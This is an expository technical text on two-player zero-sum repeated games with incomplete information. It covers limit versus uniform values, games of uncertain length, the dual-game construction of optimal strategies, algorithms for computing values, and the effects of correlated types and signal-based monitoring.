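Which notion of value fits a long game depends largely on what the players know about its length. The limit value suits players who know the length, while the uniform value, when it exists, suits players who need one strategy for every long horizon. In the running game at the prior (1/2, 1/2), the limit value is −1/8, but there is no uniform value because the endless game has a maxmin of −1/4 and a minmax of 0.

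Mertens and Zamir proved that the limit value, also called the asymptotic value, always exists in games with two informed players. The uniform value may not exist. The two are easy to confuse. For example, Castellon Koltun and colleagues list Mertens and Zamir among those who showed that the asymptotic value need not exist.

### The case for each notion

The case for the limit value rests on Mertens and Zamir's 1971 theorem, which shows that it always exists and is the same for averaged and discounted payoffs. If the infinitely repeated game is only meant to approximate long finite games, then its lack of a value is a flaw in the approximation, because each of those finite games has a value and the values of the long ones are close together.

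The weakness of this case is that no single strategy guarantees player 1 approximately the limit in all sufficiently long games. For each n, player 1 has a strategy that guarantees v_n over n stages, but the guarantee ends at stage n. However player 1 continues a strategy that secures about −1/8 over 10,000 stages, player 2 has a reply that brings the average down to about −1/4 if play goes on long enough.

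Castellon Koltun and colleagues summarise Aumann and Maschler's defence of the long-run notion. Players may not know when the game will end, or may know but find it too laborious to take the length into account. A strategy that is nearly optimal in all sufficiently long games also gives players a rule of thumb for how to play, as well as the value of the game.

These are good reasons to prefer the uniform value when there is one. When there is none, the long-run notion gives two numbers, each resulting from one player's caution. In the running game, ignoring the length worsens the payoff each player can guarantee by 1/8 per stage, compared with −1/8. The two numbers also don't predict what cautious players will get. If both use their safe strategies, the payoff is 0, because player 2's coin toss between columns 1 and 2 makes every row worth 0.

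The argument from ignorance also needs a closer look, because a player who does not know how long the game will last may still assign probabilities to its length, which the opponent may or may not share.

### When both players are equally unsure

*Repeated games with public uncertain duration process* (Neyman and Sorin, 2009) models the length of the game as a random number θ with finite expectation E(θ). Both players receive a public signal about θ before the first stage and after every stage. The signals may be uninformative, or the players may learn at stage 50 that exactly 1,000 stages remain. The value v_Θ is the value of the game whose payoff is the expected total payoff divided by E(θ).

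Under this definition, longer versions of the game count for more. If the game lasts 100 stages with probability 0.9 and 10,000 stages with probability 0.1, its expected length is 90 + 1,000 = 1,090 stages, and the long version accounts for 92 per cent of them.

If the signals carry no information, this is an ordinary weighted game in which stage t has weight P(θ ≥ t)/E(θ). Discounting is the special case in which the game stops with probability λ after each stage, so its expected length is 1/λ. The first stage has the largest weight, 1/E(θ), so v_Θ is close to v when E(θ) is large, by the estimate for general weights.

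Informative signals are harder to handle because the players can adapt to them. Neyman and Sorin prove that v_Θ still converges to v as E(θ) grows, with an error of order 1/√E(θ).

The proof uses player 1's reply from the proof for games of known length, which still works because player 1 sees the same signals as player 2. Only movements of q can push the payoff below v. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied first at each stage and then to the sum over stages, bounds the total movement before the game ends. For each type l of player 2,

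E[Σ_{t ≤ θ} |q_{t+1}(l) − q_t(l)|] ≤ Σ_t √(P(θ ≥ t) E|q_{t+1}(l) − q_t(l)|²) ≤ √E(θ) × √(q_l(1 − q_l)).

Dividing by E(θ) gives the rate. The proof must also rule out a link between the beliefs and the time left, since a high value of v just before the end would be worth little. No such link exists because, given the record and signals the players have seen so far, the next change in the belief is independent of how long the game will last.

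For the running game, the constant is 1, as it was for games of known length. With the two possible lengths above, v_Θ is therefore within 0.031 of −1/8. As long as both players are equally unsure whether the game will last 100 stages or 10,000, their uncertainty does not move the value to the maxmin or the minmax. In general the constant depends on the number of types, but Neyman and Sorin note that one can replace it with a constant that depends only on the payoffs and the numbers of actions.

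The theorem still holds if the signals depend on the players' moves, but it can fail if they depend on the types, and then v_Θ may have no limit. When signals depend on the types, a public signal can reveal the length of the game to only one player. For example, suppose a short and a long game are equally likely and both players see a lamp. If k = 1, green means long and red means short. If k = 2, the colours have the opposite meanings. Player 1 knows k and so learns the length from the lamp, but if the two types of player 1 are equally likely, player 2 still considers both lengths equally likely.

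### What private knowledge of the length cannot change

Neyman and Sorin also show that whatever a player can guarantee in the endless game remains available under any information about the length, private information included. Suppose player 1 has a strategy that yields an average of at least w − ε in every game of at least T stages. If the game turns out to be shorter than T, the total falls short of this standard by at most 2MT, where M is the largest payoff in absolute value. Therefore

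v_Θ ≥ w − ε − 2MT/E(θ).

The last term vanishes as E(θ) grows. What each player knows about θ does not matter, because the strategy's guarantee holds for each length separately.

For long expected lengths, v_Θ thus lies between the maxmin and the minmax, up to a small error. In the running game the bounds are explicit. Player 1's strategy with two running totals never loses more than 1/4 per stage plus 1/2 overall, and player 2's coin toss always gives 0, so

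−1/4 − 1/(2E(θ)) ≤ v_Θ ≤ 0.

When a uniform value exists, private knowledge of the game's length does not matter in the long run. For instance, the uniform value at p = 1/4 and q = 1/2 is −1/4, and even an opponent who knows the exact length cannot change it.

### When one player knows the length

Neyman (2012), in *The Value of Two-Person Zero-Sum Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that at priors without a uniform value, any number between the maxmin and the minmax is the value of some long finite game in which the players have different information about its length. As the expected length grows, the smallest possible value of such a game approaches the maxmin and the largest approaches the minmax.

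Adapting player 2's defence of the maxmin shows how knowledge of the length can be worth so much. Suppose only player 2 knows the length, and the possible lengths form a ladder:

| Length | Probability | Contribution to the expected length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000099 | 99 |

Each length contributes equally to the expected total, so player 1 cannot neglect any of them. Player 1 also has to choose when to disclose k without knowing the length. Suppose player 1 discloses at stage 5,000. If the game lasts 100 stages, player 2 can disclose l at the start, and player 1 loses 1/2 at almost every stage because k is still hidden. If the game lasts a million stages, player 2 hides l for the first 10,000, which is 1 per cent of the game, and then responds to what player 1 has disclosed. Player 1's timing causes player 2 difficulty only in the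 game of 10,000 stages.

Using more lengths makes this precise. Take m lengths n_1, …, n_m, each R times the one before, with probabilities proportional to 1/n_j. For any strategy of player 1, let I_j be the largest expected sum of squared changes in the belief about k that player 2 can bring about in the first n_j stages. Player 2 can achieve this maximum without using l. I_j never decreases with j and never exceeds B = Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k).

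If the length is n_j, player 2 first spends n_{j−1} stages drawing out as much information as possible while hiding l. Player 2 then discloses l in the best way for the belief reached, and plays as in the defence of the maxmin. After stage n_{j−1}, player 1 can move the belief about k by only I_j − I_{j−1} in expected squared movement. These increments add up to at most B over the whole ladder, so on average they are at most B/m. With K types of player 1, the bound from the defence of the maxmin becomes

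v_Θ ≤ maxmin + 2MK√(B/m) + 2M/R.

The second term is the loss from late disclosures, and the third is the loss from waiting. Both are small if the ladder has many widely spaced lengths. Unlike the endless game, this game has a value, so a bound that holds against each strategy of player 1 also bounds the value.

If player 1 knows the length and player 2 does not, v_Θ approaches the minmax instead. A public coin toss before the first stage to decide who learns the length gives the numbers in between, because the value of the combined game is the average of the values in the two cases, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

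The argument moves the bound far only when the uncertainty about the length is enormous. In the running game, 10,000 lengths with R = 100 bring the bound only to about −0.20, and the longest of these games has more than 10^19,999 stages. These constants are crude, and a shorter sequence of lengths might be enough. Still, the theorem does not imply that a little private information about the length moves the value far from −1/8.

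In the arms talks that inspired the model, a delegation might know when its own government planned to walk out. The limit value would then not be a safe estimate. Without a description of what each side knows about when the talks will end, the theory gives only the interval from the maxmin to the minmax.

### When no finite version exists

Castellon Koltun and colleagues use long-run criteria that finitely many actions cannot affect, called *tail-measurable* payoffs. The long-run average is one, but a discounted sum is not. Such criteria do not in general have an n-stage version.

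Without a sequence v_n the limit value is undefined, which leaves only the maxmin and the minmax of the endless game. With one informed player the maxmin is still Cav u, where u(p) is now the value of the endless game in which nobody knows the type. Player 2 can wait for player 1 to reveal information, as in the defence of the maxmin, but here waiting does not worsen player 2's payoff.

The minmax can be higher than the maxmin, as in their game without a value, even though that game's payoff does not change when finitely many stages are deleted from the record. With average payoffs, the two numbers differ only when both players have private information.

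### When the weights on the stages are uncertain

Players may also be unsure how much each stage matters. A government may not know its own discount rate, or its members may disagree about it. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, studies players whose stage weights never increase and sum to 1. Every such sequence w corresponds to a game of random length without signals, which ends after stage t with probability (w_t − w_{t+1})/w_1.

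Neyman measures the distance between two sequences of stage weights by the largest difference between them at any one stage. The sequences of any two patient players are close together on this measure. For example, equal weights over 100 stages and equal weights over a million stages are less than 0.01 apart, because no stage has a weight above 0.01 in either.

A game has *robust optimal strategies* if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that for any set of weight sequences with diameter below δ, each player has a single strategy that is within ε of optimal for every sequence in the set. The resulting payoff must also vary by at most ε across the set. Since all sufficiently patient sequences fit into one such set, each player must have a single strategy that is nearly optimal at every sufficiently long horizon. A zero-sum repeated game without a uniform value therefore cannot have robust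 optimal strategies.

Neyman proves that the converse also holds in stochastic games, where the players see the current state. To play robustly, a player treats the opening stages as a short game whose final payoff includes the uniform value of the state reached, then switches to a strategy that is good at all long horizons. Every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value, and therefore robust optimal strategies.

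This construction does not apply directly to games with one informed player, because the uninformed player does not see the state. Neyman reports, without proof, that these games still have robust optimal strategies.

Such strategies can only be approximately optimal, because exactly optimal play can change abruptly as the stage weights change. Take the one-sided game with the M-shaped graph and two equally likely types. Let the first stage have weight α, and let a very long run of later stages share the rest equally. If player 1 reveals the type by playing Top on type a and Bottom on type b, the payoff is 2 at the first stage and 0 afterwards, for a weighted total of 2α. The 3/4–1/4 lottery gives 1 at every stage. Full disclosure is better when α is above 1/2, and the lottery is better below 1/2. Using the lottery when α is slightly above 1/2 loses little, though, since at α = 0.51 it gives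 1 instead of 1.02.

Neyman also gives an example in which the difficulty comes only from the payoff, because the players have no decisions to make. The stage payoff is 1 from stage n^n until just before stage (n + 1)^(n + 1) if n is odd, and 0 if n is even. The average payoff is 0.91 after 255 stages, 0.07 after 3,124 and 0.94 after 46,655, and it never converges. Every strategy is trivially optimal at every horizon, but a small change in the weights on the stages can change the payoff by almost 1.

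In the running game at (1/2, 1/2), by contrast, the value is nearly −1/8 for all patient weight sequences. However, any single strategy of player 1 falls short of this value by at least about 1/8 for some of these sequences, and the same is true for player 2.

Neyman lists other games that have neither a uniform value nor a limit value. Guillaume Vigeral constructed a stochastic game with infinitely many actions in which v_n does not converge. Ziliotto's counterexample has finitely many states and actions, but the players cannot see the state. In these games, the value still depends on the horizon, however long it is, even when the players know it exactly.

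## Computing the value and finding optimal strategies

For a short game, a linear program finds the exact value v_n and optimal strategies. The program grows by a constant factor with every stage, so for long games it is easier to approximate the limit value v. But a player who knows v still doesn't know how to play. The recursive formula that links v_{n+1} to v_n doesn't solve this, because each player would need to know the other's strategy to follow it. Players can get a strategy by rewriting the formula for a related game, the *dual game*.

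### A linear program for short games

A player can describe a strategy without giving probabilities to complete plans, which are too numerous to list even for ten stages. Let h be a record of past actions, and let r_k(h, i) be the product of the probabilities with which type k of player 1 plays the rows in h and then row i. These weights describe the whole strategy. The ten-stage game with two types and two actions per player has 1,398,100 such weights.

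The weights obey linear constraints: for each type they sum to 1 over the rows of the first stage, and after any later record they sum to the weight of player 1's previous action. Player 2's best reply is linear too. Let V_l(h) be the total payoff from h onwards if type l of player 2 replies as well as possible, counted with the probabilities of the types and player 1's weights. For every column j,

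V_l(h) ≤ Σ_{k,i} p_k q_l G^{kl}(i, j) r_k(h, i) + Σ_i V_l(h, i, j),

where (h, i, j) is the record one stage later and V_l is 0 after the last stage. Maximising the sum of V_l over l at the empty record gives n v_n. In the one-stage running game, for example, setting all four weights to 1/2 gives V_1 = V_2 = −1/4, which add up to −1/2.

Solvers run in time polynomial in the size of such a program, but that size is of order (|I||J|)^n, where |I| and |J| are the numbers of rows and columns. The running game has eight pairs of actions per stage, so ten stages produce 8^10 (about 1.07 billion) records for each pair of types. Player 1's strategy alone has about 614 million weights, and an eleventh stage multiplies both numbers by eight.

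Poker programs instead use *regret minimisation*, in which the players improve their strategies by playing the game against each other repeatedly. Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2025), in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, state that the standard version needs computation proportional to 1/ε² to reach an error of ε, so each extra decimal digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as much computation. These methods avoid a very large linear program but still have to work through the game tree.

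Computing the ten-stage value exactly would also give little information about long games, because the 1/√n bound guarantees only that v_10 is within 0.32 of the limit in the running game.

### Closing in on the limit from both sides

Mertens and Zamir's 1971 paper includes a procedure for computing v. It starts from the maxmin, w_1 = Cav_p Vex_q u, and repeats the step

w_{m+1} = Cav_p Vex_q max{u, w_m}.

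None of these functions exceeds v, because the step maps v to itself and applying it to a smaller function cannot give a larger result. The functions also never decrease from one step to the next, so they converge to some w with w = Cav_p Vex_q max{u, w}. This is the condition on h in the proof of the upper bound on v_n, so v cannot exceed w, and therefore w = v.

A mirror procedure starts from the minmax and repeatedly applies Vex_q Cav_p min{u, ·}. It approaches v from above, so the two procedures together give an upper and a lower bound on v at every step.

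Each w_m is the value of a game with at most m rounds of public disclosure. In each round, player 1 discloses information, then player 2 does, and then player 1 decides whether to stop and receive the payoff u or continue to the next round.

In the running game, u is at least as large as the maxmin except where q* is less than p*/2, and there the maxmin is −q*. Fix p ≤ 1/2 and let q rise from 0 to 1/2. Then max{u, w_1} starts at 0, falls to −p/2 at q = p/2, climbs back to 0 at q = p, and falls to −(1/2 − p) at q = 1/2. Its convex envelope at q = 1/2 is the lower of the two low points:

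−max(p/2, 1/2 − p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals −1/6. Player 1 can split 1/2 into 1/3 and 2/3, so one step raises the lower bound at (1/2, 1/2) from −1/4 to −1/6.

For the upper bound, fix q ≤ 1/2. As p rises, min{u, minmax} follows the line −q(1 − 2p) until it meets u = q − p at p = 2q/(1 + 2q), and then falls. Its concave envelope at p = 1/2 equals its value at the meeting point, −q(1 − 2q)/(1 + 2q). Player 2 minimises this by choosing q = (√2 − 1)/2, about 0.207, which lowers the upper bound from 0 to about −0.086.

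| Functions computed | Lower bound at (1/2, 1/2) | Upper bound at (1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.250 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.167 | −0.086 |
| 3 | −0.150 | −0.101 |
| Limit | −0.125 | −0.125 |

The proof of convergence gives no rate, but the lower bounds in the running game have a closed formula. For p = 1/2 and q at most 1/4, write Q = 1 − 2q. Then

w_m(1/2, q) = −(1/2) [Q − (2Q^{1/m} − 1)^m].

The formula follows by induction. If C_m(Q) denotes −2w_m(1/2, q), one step amounts to

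C_{m+1}(Q) = min over R ≥ Q of [R − Q + C_m(R)(2Q − R)/R],

and the best R is Q^{m/(m+1)}. As m grows, (2Q^{1/m} − 1)^m tends to Q², so w_m tends to −q(1 − 2q), the limit value found earlier by solving a differential equation.

The error shrinks in proportion to 1/m. At q = 1/8 the bounds are −0.125, −0.107, −0.102 and −0.096 for m = 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the limit is −0.094. At the centre of the square, the lower bound is −0.1314 for m = 10 and −0.1256 for m = 100. So no general error guarantee for this procedure can be better than order 1/m.

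### More types and larger grids

When each player has two types, a computer can run the procedure on a grid. If p and q vary in steps of 0.01, there are 10,201 pairs of beliefs, and a small linear program gives u at each. Each iteration then requires 101 envelopes in q and 101 in p, and each envelope can be computed in a single pass through its grid points. Errors in u do not grow, because taking maxima or envelopes never increases the largest gap between two functions.

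The main obstacle to computation is the number of types. The beliefs about a player with three types fill a triangle, and those about a player with four types fill a tetrahedron. Computing each envelope value requires solving a linear program over the grid.

| Types of one player | Beliefs on a grid with steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 101 |
| 3 | 5,151 |
| 5 | about 4.6 million |
| 10 | about 4.3 trillion |

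When both players have private information, the grid needs a point for every pair of beliefs. Five types each give about 21 trillion.

*Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) uses such a grid for the infinitely repeated game with one informed player. The algorithm computes u at every grid point, then solves one more linear program to find the best splitting of the prior among these points. In the game with the M-shaped graph, a grid of quarters contains the peaks at 1/4 and 3/4, so the algorithm returns the exact value, 1. A grid of tenths does not contain them, and the highest value of u on it is 0.8, at 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, so the algorithm returns 0.8. When the payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the algorithm assumes, this error of 0.2 becomes about 0.03.

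The solution also gives the players' strategies. Player 1 uses the type-dependent lottery from the splitting lemma to draw a grid point, and player 2 follows Blackwell's rule, which requires solving one linear program per stage. For a fixed number of types, the running time is polynomial in the number of actions and in 1/ε.

Gilpin and Sandholm's proof of the error bound needs a small repair, because rounding each belief in the best splitting to the nearest grid point can shift the average away from the prior. Dividing each belief's weight among the surrounding grid points, in proportions that average to that belief, keeps the overall average equal to the prior. With K types and at least K/ε grid steps, the error then stays below ε.

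An exact algorithm is infeasible. Gilpin and Sandholm cite a game from Aumann and Maschler's book in which player 1's only optimal lottery has irrational probabilities, and with two informed players even the limit value can be transcendental. They also note that non-convex optimisation is NP-complete in general, which explains why they avoided general-purpose solvers but does not show that these particular games are hard to solve when there are many types.

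They left the case of two informed players for later work because its value was less well understood and they saw no optimisation problem that would describe it. The 1971 procedure partly fills this gap, since it approximates v for any u, but it does not produce strategies.

### What the limit leaves out

The finite values v_n and v_λ can be far more complicated than their limit, even when only player 1 has private information. In Zamir's game with payoffs 3, −1, 2 and −2, for example, u is 0 at every belief, so we learn from the limit only that player 1's average winnings vanish. Player 1 earns exactly δ at a stage by moving player 2's belief up or down by δ with equal probability.

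Suppose that player 1's total winnings over n stages are about √n φ(p) for some function φ. With one extra stage, player 1 chooses δ to maximise

δ + (1/2) δ² √n φ″(p),

the gain now minus the loss from a better-informed opponent later. The best step is δ = −1/(√n φ″(p)), which is worth −1/(2√n φ″(p)). This must match the growth of the total from √n φ to √(n+1) φ, which is about φ/(2√n). Hence

φ(p) φ″(p) = −1, with φ(0) = φ(1) = 0.

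The solution is φ(p), the height of the standard normal curve at the point with probability p to its left. Mertens and Zamir proved in the 1970s that √n v_n(p) does tend to φ(p) at every prior p. The limit is 0.175 at p = 0.1, compared with 0.40 at p = 1/2. The best step is φ(p)/√n, where n is the number of stages left. From p = 1/2, it is about 0.004 with 10,000 stages left and 0.04 with 100 left, so player 1 has to adjust the lottery throughout the game.

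Bernard De Meyer later extended the result to a wider class of games, describing the limit both through the central limit theorem and through a differential equation (Sandomirskiy, 2015, *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values*).

In some other games with u = 0 everywhere, player 1's total winnings stay bounded however long the game lasts. Sandomirskiy gives a test for this that uses only the averaged matrices. If player 2 can always find an optimal mixture for these matrices in a fixed list of N column mixtures, so that the optimal mixture changes in jumps as p varies, then the total never exceeds N times the largest difference between two types' payoffs for the same pair of actions.

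One example is a market model in which an insider knows whether an asset will be worth 0 or 1. At each stage the insider and another trader name prices, and whoever names the higher price buys a unit from the other at that price. If prices must be multiples of 0.1, the uninformed trader needs only ten price quotes, and the insider's total profit is at most 10. If traders may name any price, the total profit over n stages grows like √n. The 0.1 minimum limits the insider because any profit requires changing the price by at least that much, so the insider cannot profit by revealing the information in tiny amounts.

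Discounted values can be irregular in another way. Take the game that pays 1 at Top-Left on type 1, 1 at Bottom-Right on type 2 and 0 otherwise, for which u(p) = p(1 − p). John Mayberry studied it in 1967 for the same disarmament project. Suppose the weight λ of the current stage lies between 2/3 and 1, so that the players are very impatient. Describe the prior by two weights a and b for types 1 and 2, with a ≤ b. Player 1 always plays Top on type 1, and on type 2 plays Bottom with probability a/b. Either column then pays a/(a + b) on average. Bottom reveals type 2 and ends player 1's winnings, while Top leaves the weights a and b − a. If V(a, b) is the value times a + b, then

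V(a, b) = λa + (1 − λ) V(a, b − a).

The prior 2/5 corresponds to weights 2 and 3, which become 2 and 1 after Top. The types then exchange roles, and after Bottom the weights are 1 and 1, at which point player 1 reveals the type completely. This is Euclid's method for finding a greatest common divisor, which subtracts the smaller number from the larger until they are equal. With λ = 3/4, the value at 2/5 is about 0.347.

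The graph of v_λ has a corner at equal weights, where its slope changes from 3λ − 2 to −(3λ − 2). The recursion copies this corner, at ever smaller size, to every prior that leads to equal weights after finitely many subtractions. These are exactly the rational priors strictly between 0 and 1, so v_λ is not differentiable at any of them. The subtractions never end if the prior is irrational. Player 2's caps on the payoffs against the two types come from a tangent to v_λ, so there are many sets of caps at a corner, where v_λ has many tangents.

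### Values without strategies

When only player 1 is informed, player 1 can follow the recursive formula directly, because the only belief in it depends on player 1's strategy. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton (2014) remark in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information: the dependent case* that neither player can use the formula when both are informed.

Two stages of the running game are enough to show what can go wrong. In the last stage player 1 does best to guess the likelier l and play the row that is all zeros for it, and so

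v_1(p, q) = −min(q, 1 − q).

At the prior (1/2, 1/2), player 1 chooses a first move by tossing a coin. Player 2 has many optimal first moves. For any δ between 0 and 1/2, player 2's type 1 can play column 1 with probability 1/2 + δ and column 2 otherwise, and type 2 can do the reverse. Player 1 then loses δ at the first stage and 1/2 − δ at the last, so player 1's total payoff is −1/2 for every δ.

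After column 1 the probability that l = 1 is 1/2 + δ, but player 1 does not know δ. If player 1 assumes that δ = 0, the two types of player 2 seem equally likely and every row is optimal in the last stage, including the row of zeros for the type that does not match the column. If player 2 disclosed l fully, choosing that row loses 1 in the last stage. Player 1's total is then −3/2, three times the necessary loss, even though player 1 followed the formula at every stage.

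### The dual game

Player 1 can avoid the problem by tracking a running payoff total against each type of player 2 instead of a belief. Player 1 wants an expected total of at least −1/2 against each type, and after the first stage calculates how much more is needed against each one to reach it.

| First column | Expected payoff if l = 1 | Expected payoff if l = 2 | Still needed if l = 1 | Still needed if l = 2 | Last stage |
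|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 | Row of zeros for l = 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | 0 | Row of zeros for l = 2 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | Coin toss |

Each choice in the last column secures the payoff player 1 still needs, whatever player 2 does, so player 1 guarantees a total of −1/2 without knowing δ. Player 2 can hold the total to −1/2 by revealing l at once, so v_2(1/2, 1/2) = −1/4.

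De Meyer's dual game gives a general way to find such accounts. For player 1's strategy, it changes the original game in two respects: player 2 chooses the type l instead of receiving it from the lottery, and player 1 pays a fixed amount z_l that depends on this choice. The value of the dual game over n stages is

min_q [n v_n(p, q) − Σ_l q_l z_l].

If Σ_l q_l z_l, as a function of q, touches n v_n(p, q) from below at the prior, then the dual game has value 0, and an optimal strategy in it earns at least z_l against every type l. The average of these minimum payoffs under the prior is n v_n(p, q), so the strategy is also optimal in the original game. It takes its minimum payoffs from the exact value of the finite game, whereas Blackwell's strategy takes them from the envelope of u.

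The dual game has a recursive formula that player 1 can follow. With current floors z_l, player 1 chooses row mixtures x^k. If player 2 then plays column j, the expected payoff against type l is

g_l(j) = Σ_k p_k G^{kl}(x^k, j).

Player 1 sets new floors z_l(i, j) for the remaining stages, which may depend on the row i that player 1 has just drawn, provided that

Σ_i x̄(i) z_l(i, j) = z_l − g_l(j),

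where x̄(i) is the overall probability of row i. The floors have to vary with i because the row moves the belief about k, and some floors that player 1 can reach at one belief are out of reach at another. Everything in the calculation is either public or chosen by player 1. Player 2 has a mirror strategy with caps.

De Meyer introduced this construction in 1996 for the uninformed player in a game with one informed player, and extended it in 2005 with Alexandre Marino to two informed players with independent types. The construction gives exactly optimal strategies for a game of fixed length. Martin Heuer's earlier construction starts from the equations for the limit value and gives strategies whose loss disappears only as the game gets longer.

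The dual game also reduces what a player has to remember. Before the tenth stage of the running game there are 8^9, about 134 million, possible records of play, but player 1 needs to remember only the stage, the current p and two floors. The hard part is computing the dual value beforehand, as a function of p and the floors, for every number of remaining stages.

### When the types are correlated

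If the types are correlated, player 1's actions also change the belief about l. Suppose that each type is equally likely, that k and l agree with probability 0.8, and that player 1 plays Top with probability 0.9 on type 1 and 0.1 on type 2. Player 1 then plays Top with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if l = 1, and with probability 0.26 if l = 2. An observer who sees Top raises the probability that l = 1 from 0.5 to 0.74 before player 2 has disclosed anything.

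The posterior on l then depends on both players' strategies, and player 1 knows only their own. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton separate the two effects by giving the payoffs against each type l an extra weight, the probability that player 1 would have played the same rows so far if l were the true type. After Top, the weights are 0.74 and 0.26. With these weights added to the floors, the dual game again has a recursive formula that player 1 can follow. They found the need for extra weights surprising, because independent types require none. In that case player 1's rows are equally likely under every l, so the weights are equal and drop out.

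### Solvers for one and for two informed players

Some solvers for differential games, in which the players steer a moving system, also use the original game and its dual. Ghimire and colleagues treat games in which one player knows which of I possible payoff functions applies. Poker algorithms need a finite list of actions and slow down as the list grows, while an action in these games, such as a steering angle, can take any value. However, the informed player never needs to randomise over more than I actions at a time, and the uninformed player needs at most I + 1. The solver of Ghimire and colleagues works backwards from the end of the game, finds these actions at sampled states and beliefs, and fits a function to the resulting values.

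The new solver was tested on a game with a known exact solution, in which an attacker heads for a target that the defender does not know. As the number of actions per player rose from 16 to 144, the poker algorithms needed more computation, but the new solver did not. In a version with four moves, the new solver also came closer to the exact solution than a poker algorithm that uses neural networks.

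Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*, compute the informed player's strategy fast enough to use during play when the motion is linear and the costs are quadratic. With two types and ten moves, the tree of public beliefs has 1,024 end points. For a given disclosure plan, a standard recursion from control theory gives the best movements exactly, and the solver improves the plan by gradient descent. It solves the rest of the game about ten times per second, so the informed player can correct for random disturbances, as in their example of a drone landing under attack.

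Both solvers assume that only one player has private information. Solving the original game then gives the informed player's strategy, and solving the dual game gives the uninformed player's. In each calculation, the opponent can play a best reply without randomising. If both players have private information, the opponent's reply also reveals information, and the two calculations no longer separate in this way. According to Gensbittel and Rainer, Cardaliaguet proved that the value of a differential game with two informed players is the only solution of a differential equation with convexity constraints. However, Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton listed constructing optimal strategies as an open problem.

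Lichun Li, Cédric Langbort and Jeff Shamma give linear programs for finite repeated games in which both players have private information and their types are independent. Each player remembers the belief about their own type and an account for each type of the opponent, as in the dual game. The programs cover every sequence of actions, so their size grows exponentially with the number of stages. For discounted games, Li and colleagues compute approximately optimal strategies and bound the loss from the approximation.

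Repeated games with private types also belong to the larger class of zero-sum partially observable stochastic games, in which a hidden state may change during play and each player sees different signals about it. Aurélien Delage and colleagues developed a solver for this class that reaches any desired accuracy in finite time. It searches over probability distributions on the hidden state and both players' histories, and the number of histories also grows exponentially with the length of the game.

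## What happens when the assumptions are relaxed

The earlier theorems assume that the types are independent, that both players see both actions, and that the types never change. Dropping independence changes little. Weaker monitoring slows convergence, but the theorems still hold as long as the players' observations do not depend on the types. When hidden information keeps changing in response to the players' actions, even the limit value may not exist.

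### Correlated types

Let π_kl be the probability of the type pair (k, l). In the example from the previous section, the types agree with probability 0.8.

| | l = 1 | l = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| k = 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Player 1's choice of row can depend on k but not on l, so a disclosure by player 1 multiplies all the entries in a given line of the table by the same factor and leaves their proportions unchanged. If player 1 plays Top with probability 0.9 on type 1 and 0.1 on type 2, an observer who sees Top multiplies the first line by 1.8 and the second by 0.2. The new entries are 0.72 and 0.18 in the first line, and 0.02 and 0.08 in the second.

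The beliefs that player 1 can induce from π are therefore the tables with entries α_k π_kl, where the factors α_k are nonnegative and the entries add up to 1. Likewise, player 2 can induce the tables with entries β_l π_kl. A function of π is *I-concave* if it is concave on every set of beliefs that player 1 can induce from a single π, and *II-convex* if it is convex on every such set for player 2. Cav f is then the smallest I-concave function that is nowhere below f, and Vex f is the largest II-convex function that is nowhere above f. If the types are independent, player 1's factors change only p and player 2's change only q, so these definitions reduce to the earlier ones.

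Mertens and Zamir stated their 1971 theorem for this general case, and Renault notes that the formulas for the maxmin and minmax also extend to it. The function u(π) is now the value of the averaged matrix Σ π_kl G^{kl}.

For a single prior there is a shortcut that needs no new definitions. Let p_k and q_l be the overall probabilities of the types, and replace each matrix by

G̃^{kl} = (π_kl / (p_k q_l)) G^{kl}.

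Now suppose the types are drawn independently, with probabilities p_k and q_l. Any pair of strategies gives the same expected payoff as before, because the factor in the payoff offsets the change in probabilities. The players also have the same strategies in both games, so the two games have the same n-stage values, maxmin and minmax. This equivalence does not help to compare different priors, since the new payoffs depend on π.

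In the running game, suppose each type is equally likely and the two types agree with probability 3/4. The factor is 3/2 when the types are equal and 1/2 when they differ, so the non-revealing value becomes

−min(|p − q|/2, 3|p + q − 1|/2).

The minmax at (1/2, 1/2) is still 0, because player 1 can reply to any disclosure by moving p to q or 1 − q. The maxmin rises from −1/4 to −(4 − √13)/2, about −0.197. Player 1 reaches it by splitting 1/2 into about 0.197 and 0.803. Correlation helps player 1 here because k now carries information about l, and knowing whether the types agree is enough for player 1 to avoid all losses.

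### When the players see only signals

Suppose that after each stage the players receive signals instead of seeing the actions. A strategy of player 1 is then non-revealing if, for every column, the distribution of player 2's signal is the same for all types. The value u must be computed over all such strategies, and it can differ a good deal from the value of the averaged matrix.

One example is a game with one informed player and two equally likely types, a and b. The payoff is 1 at Top-Left on type a, 1 at Bottom-Right on type b, and 0 otherwise.

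| What player 2 sees | Non-revealing play of player 1 | Value of a long game |
|---|---|---|
| Both actions | The same mixture on both types | 1/4 |
| Only the columns | Anything | 1/2 |
| Both actions and the payoff | None exists | 0 |

If player 2 sees only the columns, player 1 can play Top on type a and Bottom on type b forever, and each column pays 1 with probability 1/2. If player 2 also sees the payoff, Top against Left and Bottom against Right both reveal the type, so no strategy of player 1 is sure to hide it. By convention, u is then −∞ at every belief strictly between 0 and 1. Since u is 0 at beliefs 0 and 1, its concave envelope is 0 everywhere.

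Renault reports that Cav u remains the uniform value in all games with one informed player and fixed types, even when the signals depend on the type. For two informed players, the maxmin and minmax formulas and the Mertens–Zamir equations hold with the new u as long as the signals depend only on the actions.

With full monitoring, v_n is within order n^(−1/2) of its limit, but with signals convergence slows to order n^(−1/3). The exponent −1/3 arises, for example, when player 2 learns something about the row only by playing a particular column that is otherwise a poor choice.

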